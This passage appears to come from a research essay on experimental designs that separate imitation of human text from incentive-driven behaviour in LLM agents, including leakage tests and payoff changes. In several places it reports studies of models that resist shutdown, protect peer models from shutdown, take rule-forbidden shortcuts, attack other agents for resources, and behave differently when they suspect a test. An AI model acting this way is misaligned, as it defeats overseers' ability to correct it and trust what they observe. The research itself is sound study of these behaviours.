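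Even in this model, an action that leads to more power can be less likely to be optimal. In one example, an action leading to a state with power 3/4 is optimal with probability 1/3, while another, leading to a state with power 2/3, is optimal with probability 2/3.

The conditions limit what the theorem can explain. It assumes that the agent sees the full state of its environment and acts optimally, and Turner and colleagues caution that real tasks and trained agents rarely meet those conditions. It also gives every shuffling equal weight, whereas developers choose rewards on purpose. Thorstad objects that the count depends on how the modeler defines the states. If the modeler replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, then by the same reasoning most agents will go there, in effect choosing to be shut down.

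Turner and Tadepalli showed that the agent only has to be retargetable, not optimal. Roughly, this means that swapping the values of the outcomes can switch its choice from the smaller set to the larger. An agent that repeats a habit from its training text whatever the payoffs would not qualify, but one that picks among the three Pac-Man outcomes at random does. The random agent survives two-thirds of the time, the same share as the optimizers, so survival alone is poor evidence that an agent is responding to incentives. The experimenter needs a random agent for comparison and has to check whether the behavior changes with the payoffs.

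Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in instrumental convergence, the idea that power is useful for most goals. But he shows that in many situations nobody can rank an agent's options by power without knowing its goals. The idea is more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, and agents deciding whether to share notes are not in that position. The theorem of Turner and colleagues also concerns a single agent's choices. To claim that any optimizer would share findings or punish defectors, a researcher needs a separate argument based on the payoffs of the game the agents are playing.

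### Two routes to the same act

Even where instrumental convergence applies, imitation can predict the same behavior, such as resisting shutdown. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, argue that reward training can lead to self-preservation because almost any goal is easier to reach if the agent keeps running. They also argue that imitating humans can have the same result. People have goals and usually want to survive, so a model trained to continue their writing learns to continue it as someone with those goals would.

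A researcher could test why agents resist shutdown by telling some of them that another copy will finish the task afterward. An agent that resists only to get the task done should then resist less, while one that is copying characters who fear death should resist about as much as before. The second prediction depends on which characters the model copies, since many characters in books hand over their work calmly. Human text contains so many kinds of behavior that "the model copied it from humans" could explain nearly any result, unless the researcher specifies in advance which examples the model is supposed to be copying.

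Training on human text can also work against an incentive. Thorstad gave the language model GPT-4o the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible and asked whether it would infect people with tumors to speed up the research. It refused and gave moral reasons. A chat answer is weak evidence of what an agent would do, but it shows that the data effect could be negative, meaning that examples of decent people may make a rewarded behavior rarer.

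### Why incentives often allow several outcomes

Predictions from incentives have a similar weakness, because a repeated game usually has many equilibria. Consider again the two agents that can share or withhold findings, with the same payoffs. Each gets 3 if both share and 1 if both withhold. If only one shares, it gets 0 and the other gets 5. Suppose the chance of another round is always 0.9, and any departure from the agreed pattern makes both agents withhold in every later round. All of the following patterns are then equilibria.

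| Pattern | A's expected total | B's expected total |
|---|---|---|
| Both always share | 30 | 30 |
| They take turns withholding, A first | 26.3 | 23.7 |
| B always shares, A withholds every second round | 39.5 | 15.8 |
| Both always withhold | 10 | 10 |

The third pattern looks like exploitation, but B still does better by keeping to it. When it is B's turn to share and get nothing, B can expect 14.2 in total by continuing. If B withholds instead, both agents withhold from then on and B can expect only 10.

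Game theorists call the general result the folk theorem. If the players are patient enough, equilibria exist for almost every possible pair of average payoffs that gives each player more than it could guarantee itself. In this game, an agent can guarantee itself 1 per round by always withholding.

The same incentives can support taking turns, steady sharing or permanent withholding. They explain why a pattern lasts once the agents have it, but chance, early moves or expectations from human text may explain why the agents have that pattern and not another. For example, Anthropic's agents all defected together, but steady cooperation may also have been an equilibrium for them.

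If the agents know they will meet only once, withholding is the only equilibrium, so continued sharing would count against the incentive explanation. When there are several equilibria, repeated runs can help show why agents settle on a particular one. Suppose groups of agents trained from scratch settle on a different pattern in each run, while groups of language models almost always take turns. Both face the same payoffs, so human text is the likely reason for the language models' choice. Agents trained from scratch can also settle on patterns unfamiliar to people, as agents trained by self-play in the board game Diplomacy have done.

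### What each explanation predicts

The table lists the predictions for the main tests, with a reason each test could mislead in the last column. A full test plan has to combine several of these tests.

| Test | If the behavior is imitation | If the behavior is incentive-driven | How the test could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disguise a familiar game but keep its payoffs | The behavior weakens | The behavior remains | The disguise may make the payoffs harder to work out |
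| Change the incentives for the same model | The behavior continues when it no longer pays | The behavior fades when it no longer pays | The model may copy people who respond to incentives |
| Remove or add examples in the training text | The behavior becomes rarer or more common | The behavior changes little under the same rewards | Reward training may need examples to get started |
| Compare checkpoints before and after reward training | The base model already has the behavior | The behavior appears or grows during reward training | Reward training may bring out something learned from text |
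| Train learners without human examples | The behavior does not appear | The function appears, without the human form | The learner may be too weak, or may reach another equilibrium |
| Compare model families | The behavior follows shared training data | The behavior follows similar rewards | Families with similar data often have similar rewards too |
| Study agents that nobody controlled | The behavior follows human accounts, even where it doesn't pay | The behavior is more common where it pays | Hidden instructions or human operators may be responsible |

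## Checking whether the model already knows the game

A model's training text may contain the experiment being run, its known results or close equivalents. This is called data leakage, and it can make agents appear to discover a result that they are only reproducing from the training text. Experimenters should therefore check for it before running other tests. The most detailed public argument about leakage in groups of agents concerns the naming game.

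### How a group of agents agreed on a letter

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, ran the naming game with groups of 24 copies of one language model. The program repeatedly picks two agents at random, and each chooses from the same list of ten letters without seeing the other's choice. If the letters match, both agents gain 100 points. If not, both lose 50. Each agent's prompt contains the results of its last five games and an instruction to maximize its own points. The prompt describes a game between "Player 1" and "Player 2", with no indication that there are 24 agents or that the partner changes.

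Groups built on each of the four models tested came to agree on a single letter. Groups of 200 agents did so too.

The researchers then cut the list to two letters, Q and M. In 10,000 trials, a Llama 3.1 agent with no memory of earlier games chose M 50.8% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from an even split. Yet all 40 groups of these agents settled on M, as did all 40 groups of Llama 3 agents and 36 of 40 groups of Llama 2 agents. Ashery and colleagues call this collective bias, a preference that appears in the group but not in the single agent. The evidence is weaker for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose groups chose M in 26 of 40 runs. Fair coin flips would give a split at least that uneven about 8% of the time.

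The Llama 3.1 agents' choices show how the bias begins. After one game, agents repeated their letter 99.4% of the time if it had matched and switched 97.3% of the time if it had not. The preference for M appeared in the third game. Agents that had failed with M and then Q went back to M 85% of the time, while those that had failed with Q and then M went back to Q only 45% of the time. These two rates would be equal if the model treated the letters alike.

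Finally, the researchers started groups in full agreement on one letter and added committed agents, which always play the other letter. In groups of 48 Llama 3 agents, one committed agent was enough to overturn agreement on Q, but overturning agreement on M took six. Llama 2 groups gave up M only when 16 of the 24 agents were committed to Q. Llama 3.1 groups that started in agreement on Q switched to M without any committed agents.

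### Two objections

Barrie and Törnberg (2025) argued in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* that none of this had to be spontaneous. They first objected to a rule in the simulation code that makes agents discard every word except the last one that matched. They wrote that, with this rule, it is trivial that agents pick the word again.

This objection seems to be about the wrong agents. The critics cite a file called NG_module.py. According to the notes in their own copy of the code, cjbarrie's *AI-norms*, that file generates data for the theoretical naming game, an older model with simple rule-following agents. Other scripts run the language models. The supplement to the original study also gives the discarding rule only for the theoretical model. The language-model agents keep their last five games, including the failures. So when a language-model agent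 repeats a letter that matched, the repetition probably comes from the model itself.

Barrie and Törnberg's more serious objection was data leakage. They gave the game's instructions to 14 models, ten times each, and asked whether the setup resembled any theory in social science, what the best move was after a success, and how the game would converge. Most models identified a coordination game, in which players gain by making the same choice, and recommended repeating a successful choice. Fewer predicted how the game would end. GPT-4.1 did not identify it as the naming game but described its logic well. Barrie and Törnberg concluded that the agents could be forming a convention or reproducing what they know about such games, and that the results would look the same either way.

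### How well the reply holds up

*Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) reports a test that asked eight models, five times each, whether they were facing one player or a whole population. Every answer was one player. Research on the naming game mostly concerns large populations, so the paper treats this as a strong sign that the models weren't drawing on that research. The inference is reasonable but limited, because the prompt describes two players. The models may simply have understood the prompt, and they could still be using what textbooks teach about two-player coordination.

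Flint Ashery and colleagues also argued that the strategy the models recite would keep a large group from ever agreeing. GPT-4.1 had answered that rational players "lock in" to their first successful choice. If agents did that, some would lock in on Q and others on M.

A more flexible version of the strategy also fails to explain the agreement. Suppose agents repeat a letter after a match and adopt their partner's letter after a mismatch. When a Q player meets an M player, they swap letters, so a group with 14 agents on Q and 10 on M keeps that split forever. The agents must therefore have agreed because they sometimes departed from the strategy, as they did after two failures. This refutes the claim that they were following a memorized best move, but it doesn't show where the departures came from.

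The committed-minority results are weaker evidence. Flint Ashery and colleagues reasoned that a model following a script would stay with the established letter, so a minority could not overturn it. The minorities' success rules out a script with a fixed ending. But a model that had learned from human text to go along with its recent partners would also give way to a committed minority.

The Llama 3.1 groups that switched from Q to M unprompted are harder for the critics to explain. Every agent remembered five successes with Q, and both the textbook strategy and the payoffs favored playing Q again. An agent that tried M could expect to lose 50 points instead of gaining 100. The switch is therefore evidence against the idea that the agents were reciting a memorized strategy, but it is equally strong evidence against an explanation from incentives. The experimenters had also set up these groups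 to agree on Q, which no Llama 3.1 group had done by itself in the 40 earlier runs.

In their reply, the researchers accept that leakage may make a different game, the ultimatum game, unusable for testing language models. In that game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. The researchers had tried it informally in early 2024 and asked the models about their choices. Most answered that they had relied on the existing literature, though a model's account of its own reasons is not very reliable. The researchers had chosen the naming game partly because no agent could learn from published results whether to pick Q or M.

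### Two meanings of "emergent"

The two sides are partly arguing about different things. Ashery and colleagues call a convention emergent if it arises from local interactions without a central authority. Barrie and Törnberg want evidence that the behavior doesn't reflect the training data. A convention can easily meet the first standard but not the second.

In a follow-up by the original group, *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) recorded how likely each model was to choose each of two words after each of the 1,365 possible memories of up to five games. They then built simple agents that chose words by looking up these probabilities in a table. Groups of these agents behaved much like groups of the language models. A lookup table can't recall a paper during the game or aim for agreement across the group, so the agreement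 comes from the interactions. But the probabilities come from the models' training, and human text may well have shaped them.

*In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) similarly describes the original study as interesting but not designed to show where language models' norms come from.

The payoffs can't explain why groups prefer M, because matching on Q earns the same payoff. At most they explain why the agents match at all, and even that is uncertain, because GPT-4o agents in *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (2026) reached agreement in a naming game with no explicit rewards. Chance can't explain why 40 out of 40 groups settled on M either, so the preference must come from something in the model. Flint and colleagues suspect that pretraining and post-training both contribute to such biases and say their effects are hard to separate. The preference may also be an accident of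 training rather than a copy of human behavior.

### Asking the model what it recognizes

Barrie and Törnberg's questions are a good start for any experiment, but they are somewhat leading. A model asked which theory a setup resembles will usually name one, and asking how a game will converge implies that the game will converge. A better first question is what the text describes. The experimenter should ask this of the same model that will play, in a new session, using the exact prompt from the experiment.

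The experimenter also needs to know how often the model claims to recognize games that don't exist. Suppose it names a known game in nine out of ten sessions with the real prompt, and in six out of ten with a game the experimenter has just made up. Much of the apparent recognition is then the model's tendency to name a game even when it doesn't recognize one.

Asking a model about specific findings can show whether it was trained on the results or has only general knowledge. For example, in experiments with people, a committed minority of about 25% was enough to overturn a convention. A model that can give this figure has probably learned from the research, but one that can only explain why matching is rewarded may have worked that out from the prompt.

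### Comparing with agents that only follow rules

Simple programmed agents show how much of a result needs no training text. In the theoretical naming game, each agent has a list of words. One agent says a word from its list, and if the other agent has that word, both delete all their other words. If not, the listener adds the word to its list. Suppose an agent that knows only Q speaks to one that knows only M. The listener now has both words. If it next hears M from another agent, it and that agent both keep only M.

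These agents have learned nothing from humans and are not trying to earn points, yet they reliably end up with one shared word. Ashery and colleagues averaged 10,000 runs and found that successful matches rose in closely the same way as they did among the language models. Agreement alone is therefore poor evidence for either imitation or incentives.

The comparison is more useful for finding what simple rules can't reproduce. When Flint and colleagues gave the simple agents a fixed preference for one word, groups of those agents strengthened it. Groups of language models did this too, but they also developed preferences that single agents lacked, and sometimes reversed the ones single agents had. The origin of these reversals needs explaining. For example, a single Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more favored "gay".

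### Disguising the game

A disguise changes a game's names and story but keeps its payoffs. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment that called the two choices blue and yellow and never mentioned prisons or the prisoner's dilemma. But the prompt gave the payoff for every combination of choices, and a model may need only those payoffs to recognize the game.

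In the naming game, Ashery and colleagues replaced the letters with random strings like "XtmT2C" and rewrote the prompt in two other styles. Biased agreement appeared each time, so the effect doesn't depend on familiar letters or one wording. But the prompts still described a game that rewards matching. Barrie and Törnberg doubt that unusual symbols could hide that structure, and today's stronger models are probably even more likely to recognize it. The experimenter should therefore repeat the recognition questions with the disguised prompt. If the model still identifies the game, we learn little about leakage from seeing the same behavior with that prompt.

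### Why filters miss leaked games

Developers usually try to keep tests out of training data by deleting documents that share a string of words with a test, for example 13 words in a row. This method doesn't remove documents that explain the same problem in different words.

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, measured how much these filters miss. They searched the training data of Olmo 3, which is public, for semantic duplicates, covering all of the post-training data and a random 1% of the pretraining data. A semantic duplicate is a training example that is worded differently from a test problem but shares its underlying logic, so that learning to solve the example is enough to solve the problem. A program first found the passages closest in meaning to each problem, and a language model then judged whether they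 were duplicates.

Duplicates were found for 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a set of programming-contest problems, and for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. No standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates. All the filters combined removed 10.87% for CodeForces and 0.57% for MBPP.

Training on duplicates of some test problems also improves a model's scores on other problems in the same test. Spiesberger and colleagues trained models on duplicates of half the problems in a reasoning test called MuSR, using four duplicates per 10,000 training examples, a rate they estimated to be realistic. Scores on the other half of the test rose by 10 to 11 percentage points. In most of their experiments, scores on related tests did not improve.

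Nobody has made the same measurements for social games, but there is reason to expect worse results, because stories about drivers settling on one side of the road or traders settling on one currency have the same logic as the naming game but share no wording with the prompt.

### Changing the rules so the familiar answer is wrong

If a model knows the standard answer, the experimenter can change the game so that this answer loses. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) applies this method to 11 kinds of task, including chess with the knights and bishops swapped and addition in other number bases. In base 9, 27 + 62 is 100, but a model that uses base 10 will answer 89. The models did better than chance on most of the altered tasks but consistently worse than on the normal versions.

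A model might also fail because it didn't understand the new rule. Wu and colleagues checked for this with much easier questions, such as which number comes after 18 in base 9. A model that answers 20 has understood the rule, so if it then answers 89 to the addition problem, habit is a more likely explanation. The method is still useful, but the scores are out of date because GPT-4 was among the strongest models tested and current models are far more capable.

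Georgousis, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Counterfactual Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, applied it to repeated games. In rock-paper-scissors, the standard advice is to play each move a third of the time. They tripled the stakes whenever rock meets paper. If $r$, $p$ and $s$ are the probabilities of rock, paper and scissors, a player can't be exploited when every move earns an opponent zero on average:

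$$\text{rock: } s - 3p = 0 \qquad \text{paper: } 3r - s = 0 \qquad \text{scissors: } p - r = 0$$

The solution is to play rock one-fifth of the time, paper one-fifth and scissors three-fifths. If a player still chooses each move a third of the time, an opponent can win an average of two-thirds of a point per round by always playing paper.

The researchers also turned the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, where cooperating is the best reply to a partner who cooperates. In their original game, two cooperators got 4 each, two defectors got 2 each, and a lone defector got 6 while its partner got 1. Cutting the 6 to 3 would be enough to make it a stag hunt. An agent that still defected against a reliable cooperator would then get 3 instead of 4 each round. In another version, they kept the original payoffs but renamed the choices after the stag hunt, to see whether the models responded to the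 names or the payoffs. The models, from 2024 and 2025, were limited in how well they adapted to changed incentives.

In the naming game, an experimenter could reward agents for choosing different letters. If the agents still converged on one letter, they would be playing the familiar version of the game even though it lost them points.

### Inventing new games

Barrie and Törnberg suggest inventing a game that the model can't have seen, but point out that it must also be worth studying. In *General Social Agents*, Manning and Horton (2025) show how to produce many such games. They started from a game in which two players each request an amount between 11 and 20, and a player who asks for exactly one less than the other gets a bonus. Manning and Horton then varied the range of choices, the size and type of bonus, how the money is divided and several other features. The combinations made 883,320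 games, some cooperative and others purely competitive.

In one study, 4,500 people each played one of 1,500 randomly drawn games. Language-model agents with instructions based on a theory of strategic reasoning predicted the human choices better than the same model without instructions. This kind of sampling is also useful for leakage tests. If the experimenter publishes the rules for generating games in advance and then picks games at random, nobody can select the ones that give a convenient result. A few of the games may have appeared in the training text, but they can have little effect on an average over 1,500.

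Manning and Horton say that nearly all of their games are surely new to language models, but also that it is impossible in practice to guarantee that a model has never seen the test data. Results from MuSR suggest that a model trained on some problems in a family may do better on the rest, so a new version of a well-known game is less new than it looks. Experimenters should therefore also include games with a different structure. Even then, a model can bring human habits, such as splitting things evenly, to a game that nobody has played before. Testing where those habits came from requires control over the training text.

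### Knowing a game and responding to its payoffs

A model can recognize a game and still choose its moves based on their payoffs. Barrie and Törnberg mention research that found economics students more likely than others to reach equilibrium in coordination games. Those students may have learned about the games in class, but that doesn't mean they ignored the money.

*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) defends this view for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In tournaments, the models' play depended on the opponent and on the chance of another round. Some opponents acted partly at random, so the models could not have memorized the sequence of moves. These results are good evidence against a fixed, memorized answer but weaker evidence against imitation, because textbooks also teach flexible strategies, such as copying the opponent's last move, and explain why cooperation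 makes more sense when the game is likely to continue. To separate imitation from a response to incentives, an experimenter has to change the payoffs in ways the textbooks don't cover.

A model that doesn't recognize a game may still be imitating humans. Even if its training data didn't include the ultimatum game, it may have learned from thousands of stories that people resent a stingy offer.

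## Changing the incentives while the model stays the same

Experimenters can test a behavior by changing its payoff and keeping the same model, which is much cheaper than training a new one. If agents post their findings because posting helps them, they should post less when it stops helping, but if they post because people in their training text did, they should carry on. Experimenters can remove the payoff, reverse it, change its size in steps, or keep it fixed and change only the wording.

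If an agent continues a behavior after the incentive for it is gone, it may be copying people, or it may have learned the habit during reward training. Telling these two explanations apart requires earlier checkpoints of the same model.

### Removing the payoff

Removing the payoff means making the behavior useless while leaving it possible, as when agents that could share findings have unrelated tasks.

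*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko) tested ten models on routine computer tasks with an approved procedure and a shortcut that the rules usually forbade. There were seven tasks in eight variants each, and each model did every variant three times, for 1,680 runs in total. The models took the shortcut in 86 runs (5.1%).

In two of the variants, the rules allowed the shortcut, but it helped finish the task in only one of them. The models took it 7.6 percentage points less often when it didn't help, a difference of 16 runs out of 210 per variant. Permission can't explain this difference, because it was the same in both variants.

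Blocking the approved procedure had the largest effect, raising the shortcut rate by 15.7 points, or 33 runs. Telling the models that success was critical produced no comparable rise. An incentive depends on how much more one option earns than another. When the approved procedure was open, the models finished 98.9% of the tasks, so making a task more important gave them little extra reason to take the shortcut. These results favor the incentive explanation, though mainly for a few models, since two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 cases.

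Some behavior has no obvious payoff to remove. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports that models protected other models from shutdown without being asked to and without any wording that stressed a goal. Protecting the other model worked against the assigned task, so the models can't have done it only to complete that task. This doesn't show that they were copying loyal colleagues from human text. Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, lists explanations that the researchers consider possible, including patterns in the training data and an overly broad idea of harm from safety training. In a replication, *Peer Preservation in LLMs*, models protected a human employee from dismissal about as strongly as an AI from shutdown, which fits both explanations.

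### Reversing the payoff

If the action that used to earn more now earns less, an agent driven by incentives should switch to the other action, while an agent that imitates humans should keep choosing the old one out of habit.

*When Identity Overrides Incentives* comes close to reversing the incentives. Four agents played an industrialist, a government, an activist and a citizen, and each chose between a green action and its opposite. The payoffs made it an equilibrium for all four to act green in 41 scenarios, while in the other 12 the equilibrium was for all four to do the opposite. The researchers ran every scenario with and without personas, and with and without a table of payoffs.

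Agents with personas almost never reached the polluting equilibrium, even when they could see the payoffs. Without personas but with the payoff table, groups of Qwen-32B agents reached it in 90% of runs and groups of Qwen-7B agents in 65%. From this result alone, we might conclude that Qwen-32B follows payoffs when it has no persona.

The green scenarios contradict that conclusion. Showing the payoffs should have supported the green equilibrium, but without personas, Qwen-32B groups reached it in only 16.6% of runs when the payoffs were shown, compared with 96.1% when they were hidden. This may be because a payoff table leads the model to act like the self-interested player in a game theory textbook, whatever payoffs it lists.

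These figures exaggerate the change in each agent, because a run counts only if all four agents choose the equilibrium action. If the four chose independently and were equally likely to act green, 16.6% would mean that each acted green about 64% of the time. Groups of Llama-8B and Mistral-7B agents never reached the polluting equilibrium, but a single agent in each group could have prevented it. The agents kept their role names even without personas, and reaching that equilibrium required the one called an environmental activist to choose not to campaign.

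The researchers also wrote each scenario's story to match its payoffs, so agents could have followed the story and ignored the payoffs. A cleaner reversal would use a neutral story and change only the payoffs.

### Changing the payoff in steps

Changing a payoff in steps shows whether agents respond at the point where the best choice changes. Suppose an agent plays the sharing game with a 60% chance of another round each time. Its partner is a program that shares until the agent withholds once, then withholds for good, and the agent knows this. Sharing in every round earns an expected 3/(1 − 0.6) = 7.5. If $T$ is the payoff for withholding from a partner that shares, always withholding earns

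$$T + \frac{0.6}{1-0.6} = T + 1.5$$

The two totals are equal when $T$ is 6, so an agent that works out the payoffs should switch at about 6 as the experimenter raises $T$ from 4 to 8. An agent that has copied a habit of sharing has no particular reason to switch there.

Other changes to the payoffs should make no difference. Multiplying every payoff by ten, for example, leaves the best choice unchanged. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, with five models that each played a ten-round prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself. They ran 10,000 games in five languages, using ten payoff scales from one-hundredth to 1,000 times the original.

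The scale affected all five models, often in opposite directions. Grok 4.20's cooperation rate ranged from 27% to 91%, and Claude Haiku 4.5's from 37% to 45%. An agent that responds only to incentives wouldn't change its behavior with the scale. Grok's shift doesn't look much like imitation either, because the size of the stakes usually has only a modest effect on people. The largest changes were near the bottom of the scale, so the models may have been reacting to how small or fractional numbers look.

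An experimenter who raised only one payoff could easily have mistaken such a shift for a response to incentives. A step test therefore needs a rescaled version of the same game as a control.

### Changing only the wording

New wording, like a disguise, should affect imitation more than incentive-driven behavior, because different words are associated with different parts of the training text.

*How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, 2026) reports on three models that cooperated in every round of a 50-round prisoner's dilemma. The models still cooperated at least 89% of the time after the researchers removed the game's name and rescaled its payoffs. But when the researchers renamed "Cooperate" and "Defect" to "Circle" and "Square", the cooperation rates fell to between 36% and 52%. Much of the cooperation therefore depended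 on the actions' names.

Even without descriptive wording, the models often failed to follow the payoffs. In 48 randomly generated games with neutral labels, the best model played close to an equilibrium in 42% of the games, and Llama-3-70B in none. These are older models, and current ones are probably much better at working out an unfamiliar game.

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) changed a single sentence in the prompt. Their agents lived on a grid similar to Sugarscape, an older simulation. The agents used energy at every step and died when it ran out, but the prompt didn't tell them to survive. In one test, two agents started with little energy and no food, and each could share its energy or kill the other and take its energy.

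GPT-4o agents attacked in 83.3% of these trials. When the prompt added that the agent was a player in a simulation game, they attacked in 16.7%, although the rules for energy and death were the same. The reported percentages are all multiples of one-sixth, which suggests six trials per condition. That would mean GPT-4o agents attacked in five trials without the added wording and one with it. With so few trials, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 8% of the time. Gemini-2.5-Pro attacked in half the trials with either wording.

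Wording can matter as much as a change in payoffs. In a follow-up to *Instrumental Choices*, two Gemini models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs when the approved procedure was blocked. Letting them complete the task by reporting the obstacle cut this to 4 of 18. Reminding them of the policy, without adding a new way to complete the task, also cut it to 4 of 18.

New wording can have a larger effect in a group, because each agent also reacts to the changed behavior of the others. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) proposes measuring this by comparing agents that play against fixed programs with agents that play against each other. If new wording shifts cooperation by 5 points against programs and by 20 points between agents, the interaction has added 15 points.

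### When a model copies people who respond to incentives

Masumori and Ikegami also told agents to fetch a treasure. GPT-4o agents complied in every run when the path was safe, but in only a third of runs when it crossed a deadly poison zone. The agents clearly responded to the changed payoff, but a model that had learned from stories about people who avoid poison would respond the same way. Masumori and Ikegami attribute the survival behavior to human text, though they had no comparison model trained without it.

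The main weakness of changing the incentives is that a model copying humans will also respond to payoffs, because human text describes people who work harder for a bonus, cheat when nobody is checking and stop helping those who never help back. So a response to payoffs is not enough to show that incentives produced the behavior. The experimenter needs payoffs under which the best play differs from typical human play.

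A game with a known last round is such a case. In the textbook analysis, both players defect in the last round because there is no future cooperation to protect. Defecting in the second-to-last round then can't jeopardize later cooperation, so they defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

In *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017) reanalyzed data on 340 people from five earlier experiments and ran a new one. People learned to cooperate up to a certain round and then defect for the rest of the game, and they began defecting earlier as they gained experience. Few experienced players cooperated in the last round, so a model's defection in that round alone would not show whether it was copying experienced players or working out the payoffs.

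Earlier rounds can separate them if the partner is a program. Suppose the sharing game lasts exactly ten rounds, and the partner shares in the first round and then copies the agent's previous move. The agent knows the game's length and the partner's rule. As before, each player gets 3 if both share and 1 if both withhold. If only one withholds, that player gets 5 and the other gets 0.

| What the agent does | Agent's total | Likely source |
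|---|---|---|
| Shares in every round | 30 | A copied habit of helping colleagues |
| Withholds only in round 10 | 32 | Working out the payoffs |
| Withholds from round 8 onward | 28 | Copying experienced human players |
| Always withholds | 14 | Repeating the textbook answer |

Withholding only at the end is best because the program can't retaliate after round 10. The textbook answer does badly here because it assumes a partner who reasons the same way. Round 8 is only an example of when people might stop sharing. People in the experiments played other people, who might defect first, so the experimenter should also have people play this exact game.

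Agents may have learned even the best strategy in these games from their training text. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025), an agent defected in the final round and explained that there were no future rounds to consider, which is the standard argument for defecting at that point.

The experimenter can deal with this by raising the payoff for withholding alone from 5 to 8. Withholding only in round 10 now earns 35, but withholding in every second round, starting with round 2, earns 43. The agent gets 8 when it withholds and 0 in the next round, when it shares and the program withholds in return. The program then shares again, so the agent averages 4 per round over this cycle, compared with 3 for steady sharing. People rarely describe such a strategy, so an agent that adopts it when the payoff rises is probably working out the payoffs.

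A model may also match neither people nor the best play. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) had groups of four Qwen 2.5 agents play a game for ten rounds, with 20 tokens each per round. Each token put into a shared pot returned 0.4 tokens to every player, so the contributor lost 0.6 tokens, and each player did best by contributing nothing. People start by contributing about half their tokens and contribute 0.91 fewer each round. The models' contributions rose slightly on average. Even when the prompt identified the final round, the largest model almost always contributed its usual amount.

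Teo concludes that the models retrieve a response to the type of game rather than working through the rounds. But these are small, older models, and Teo notes that more capable ones do defect in the last round. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), an agent chose 5.25 in the final round, exactly the best reply to its opponent, which suggests that it calculated the answer.

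Models that behave differently from people in an experiment may still be imitating humans. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, several models cooperated more than 80% of the time in a setup where people averaged 28.5%. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) finds that models in 15 studies were generally fairer, more cooperative or closer to equilibrium than people. The models may be copying the people in novels and advice columns, who could well be more generous than experimental subjects, or post-training may have made the models more cooperative.

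### Signs that a payoff test has failed

Points create an incentive only if the agent has some reason to value them. Researchers can easily check this by having the agent choose between 10 points and 2 points, with no other player involved. If it doesn't nearly always take the 10, they can learn little about incentives from its choices in the full game. In the Sugarscape-style study, the prompt gave agents no reason to value energy or survival, so if they did value either, that must have come from their training.

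Agents can also misread payoffs. The game that Han and colleagues used stated its payoffs as penalties, which the agents were supposed to keep low:

| | Other chooses A | Other chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent chooses A** | 6, 6 | 0, 10 |
| **Agent chooses B** | 10, 0 | 2, 2 |

Qwen3 and Grok chose B, the cooperative option, more often when the prompt called them selfish than when it called them cooperative, at every payoff scale. Han and colleagues did not establish why, but the models would show this pattern if they read the penalties as rewards. A selfish agent that wanted high numbers would choose B, which gives it 10 instead of 6 if the other agent chooses A, and 2 instead of 0 if the other chooses B. A cooperative pair would both choose A, for the highest joint total of 12. The Arabic and Chinese prompts told agents to maximize a reward. Researchers could check for this mistake before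 the experiment by asking agents a few questions such as "Which result is better for you, 2 or 6?"

Sometimes the agent lacks the information that creates the incentive. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), models kept cooperating about 90% of the time through all 15 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. The first version of the paper counted this as a departure from the best play in a game with a known end, but nobody had told the models when the game would end. The researchers later corrected the comparison.

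An agent that suspects it is being tested may behave well because it expects someone to judge it. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues searched their transcripts for such suspicion and found 11 clear cases in the 1,680 runs. The model did not take the shortcut in ten of them. The search could detect only suspicion that a model stated, so the true number may be higher.

Finally, the prompt can hint at the answer. Masumori and Ikegami's instructions said that agents could "attack and kill other agents" to get their energy, which named both the act and its reward. Milder wording gave similar results, but attacking was still listed as an option. Stressing the goal can have the same effect as a hint. Kahn describes Google DeepMind research that found earlier cases of models scheming to avoid shutdown came largely from prompts that emphasized completing the task. When the researchers removed that language,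 the behavior almost disappeared.

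## Removing or adding examples in the training text

An agent that responds to payoffs may have copied people who respond to payoffs, so its response doesn't rule out imitation. Retraining the agent on altered text is the most direct test of imitation because it changes the examples, which are the suspected cause, and keeps the incentives the same.

To test whether agents learned from human text to share findings, the experimenter first defines which documents count as examples, such as any text in which someone gives a colleague useful information unasked. The experimenter filters out these documents and replaces them with other text, because a smaller corpus could itself change the model. They then train a new model from scratch, with the same settings and post-training as the original, and test both models in situations like those in the removed documents and in situations unlike them.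 If the new model shares less in both kinds of situation, the original had learned a general tendency to share from the documents, whereas a drop only in the similar situations means it had learned specific cases.

Adding examples costs less than removing them, but it shows only that examples can produce a behavior. A model may learn to share from 10,000 synthetic stories even if ordinary web text has nothing to do with why existing models share. Removing examples shows whether the ones already in the corpus helped to produce the behavior.

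### The *Alignment Pretraining* experiment

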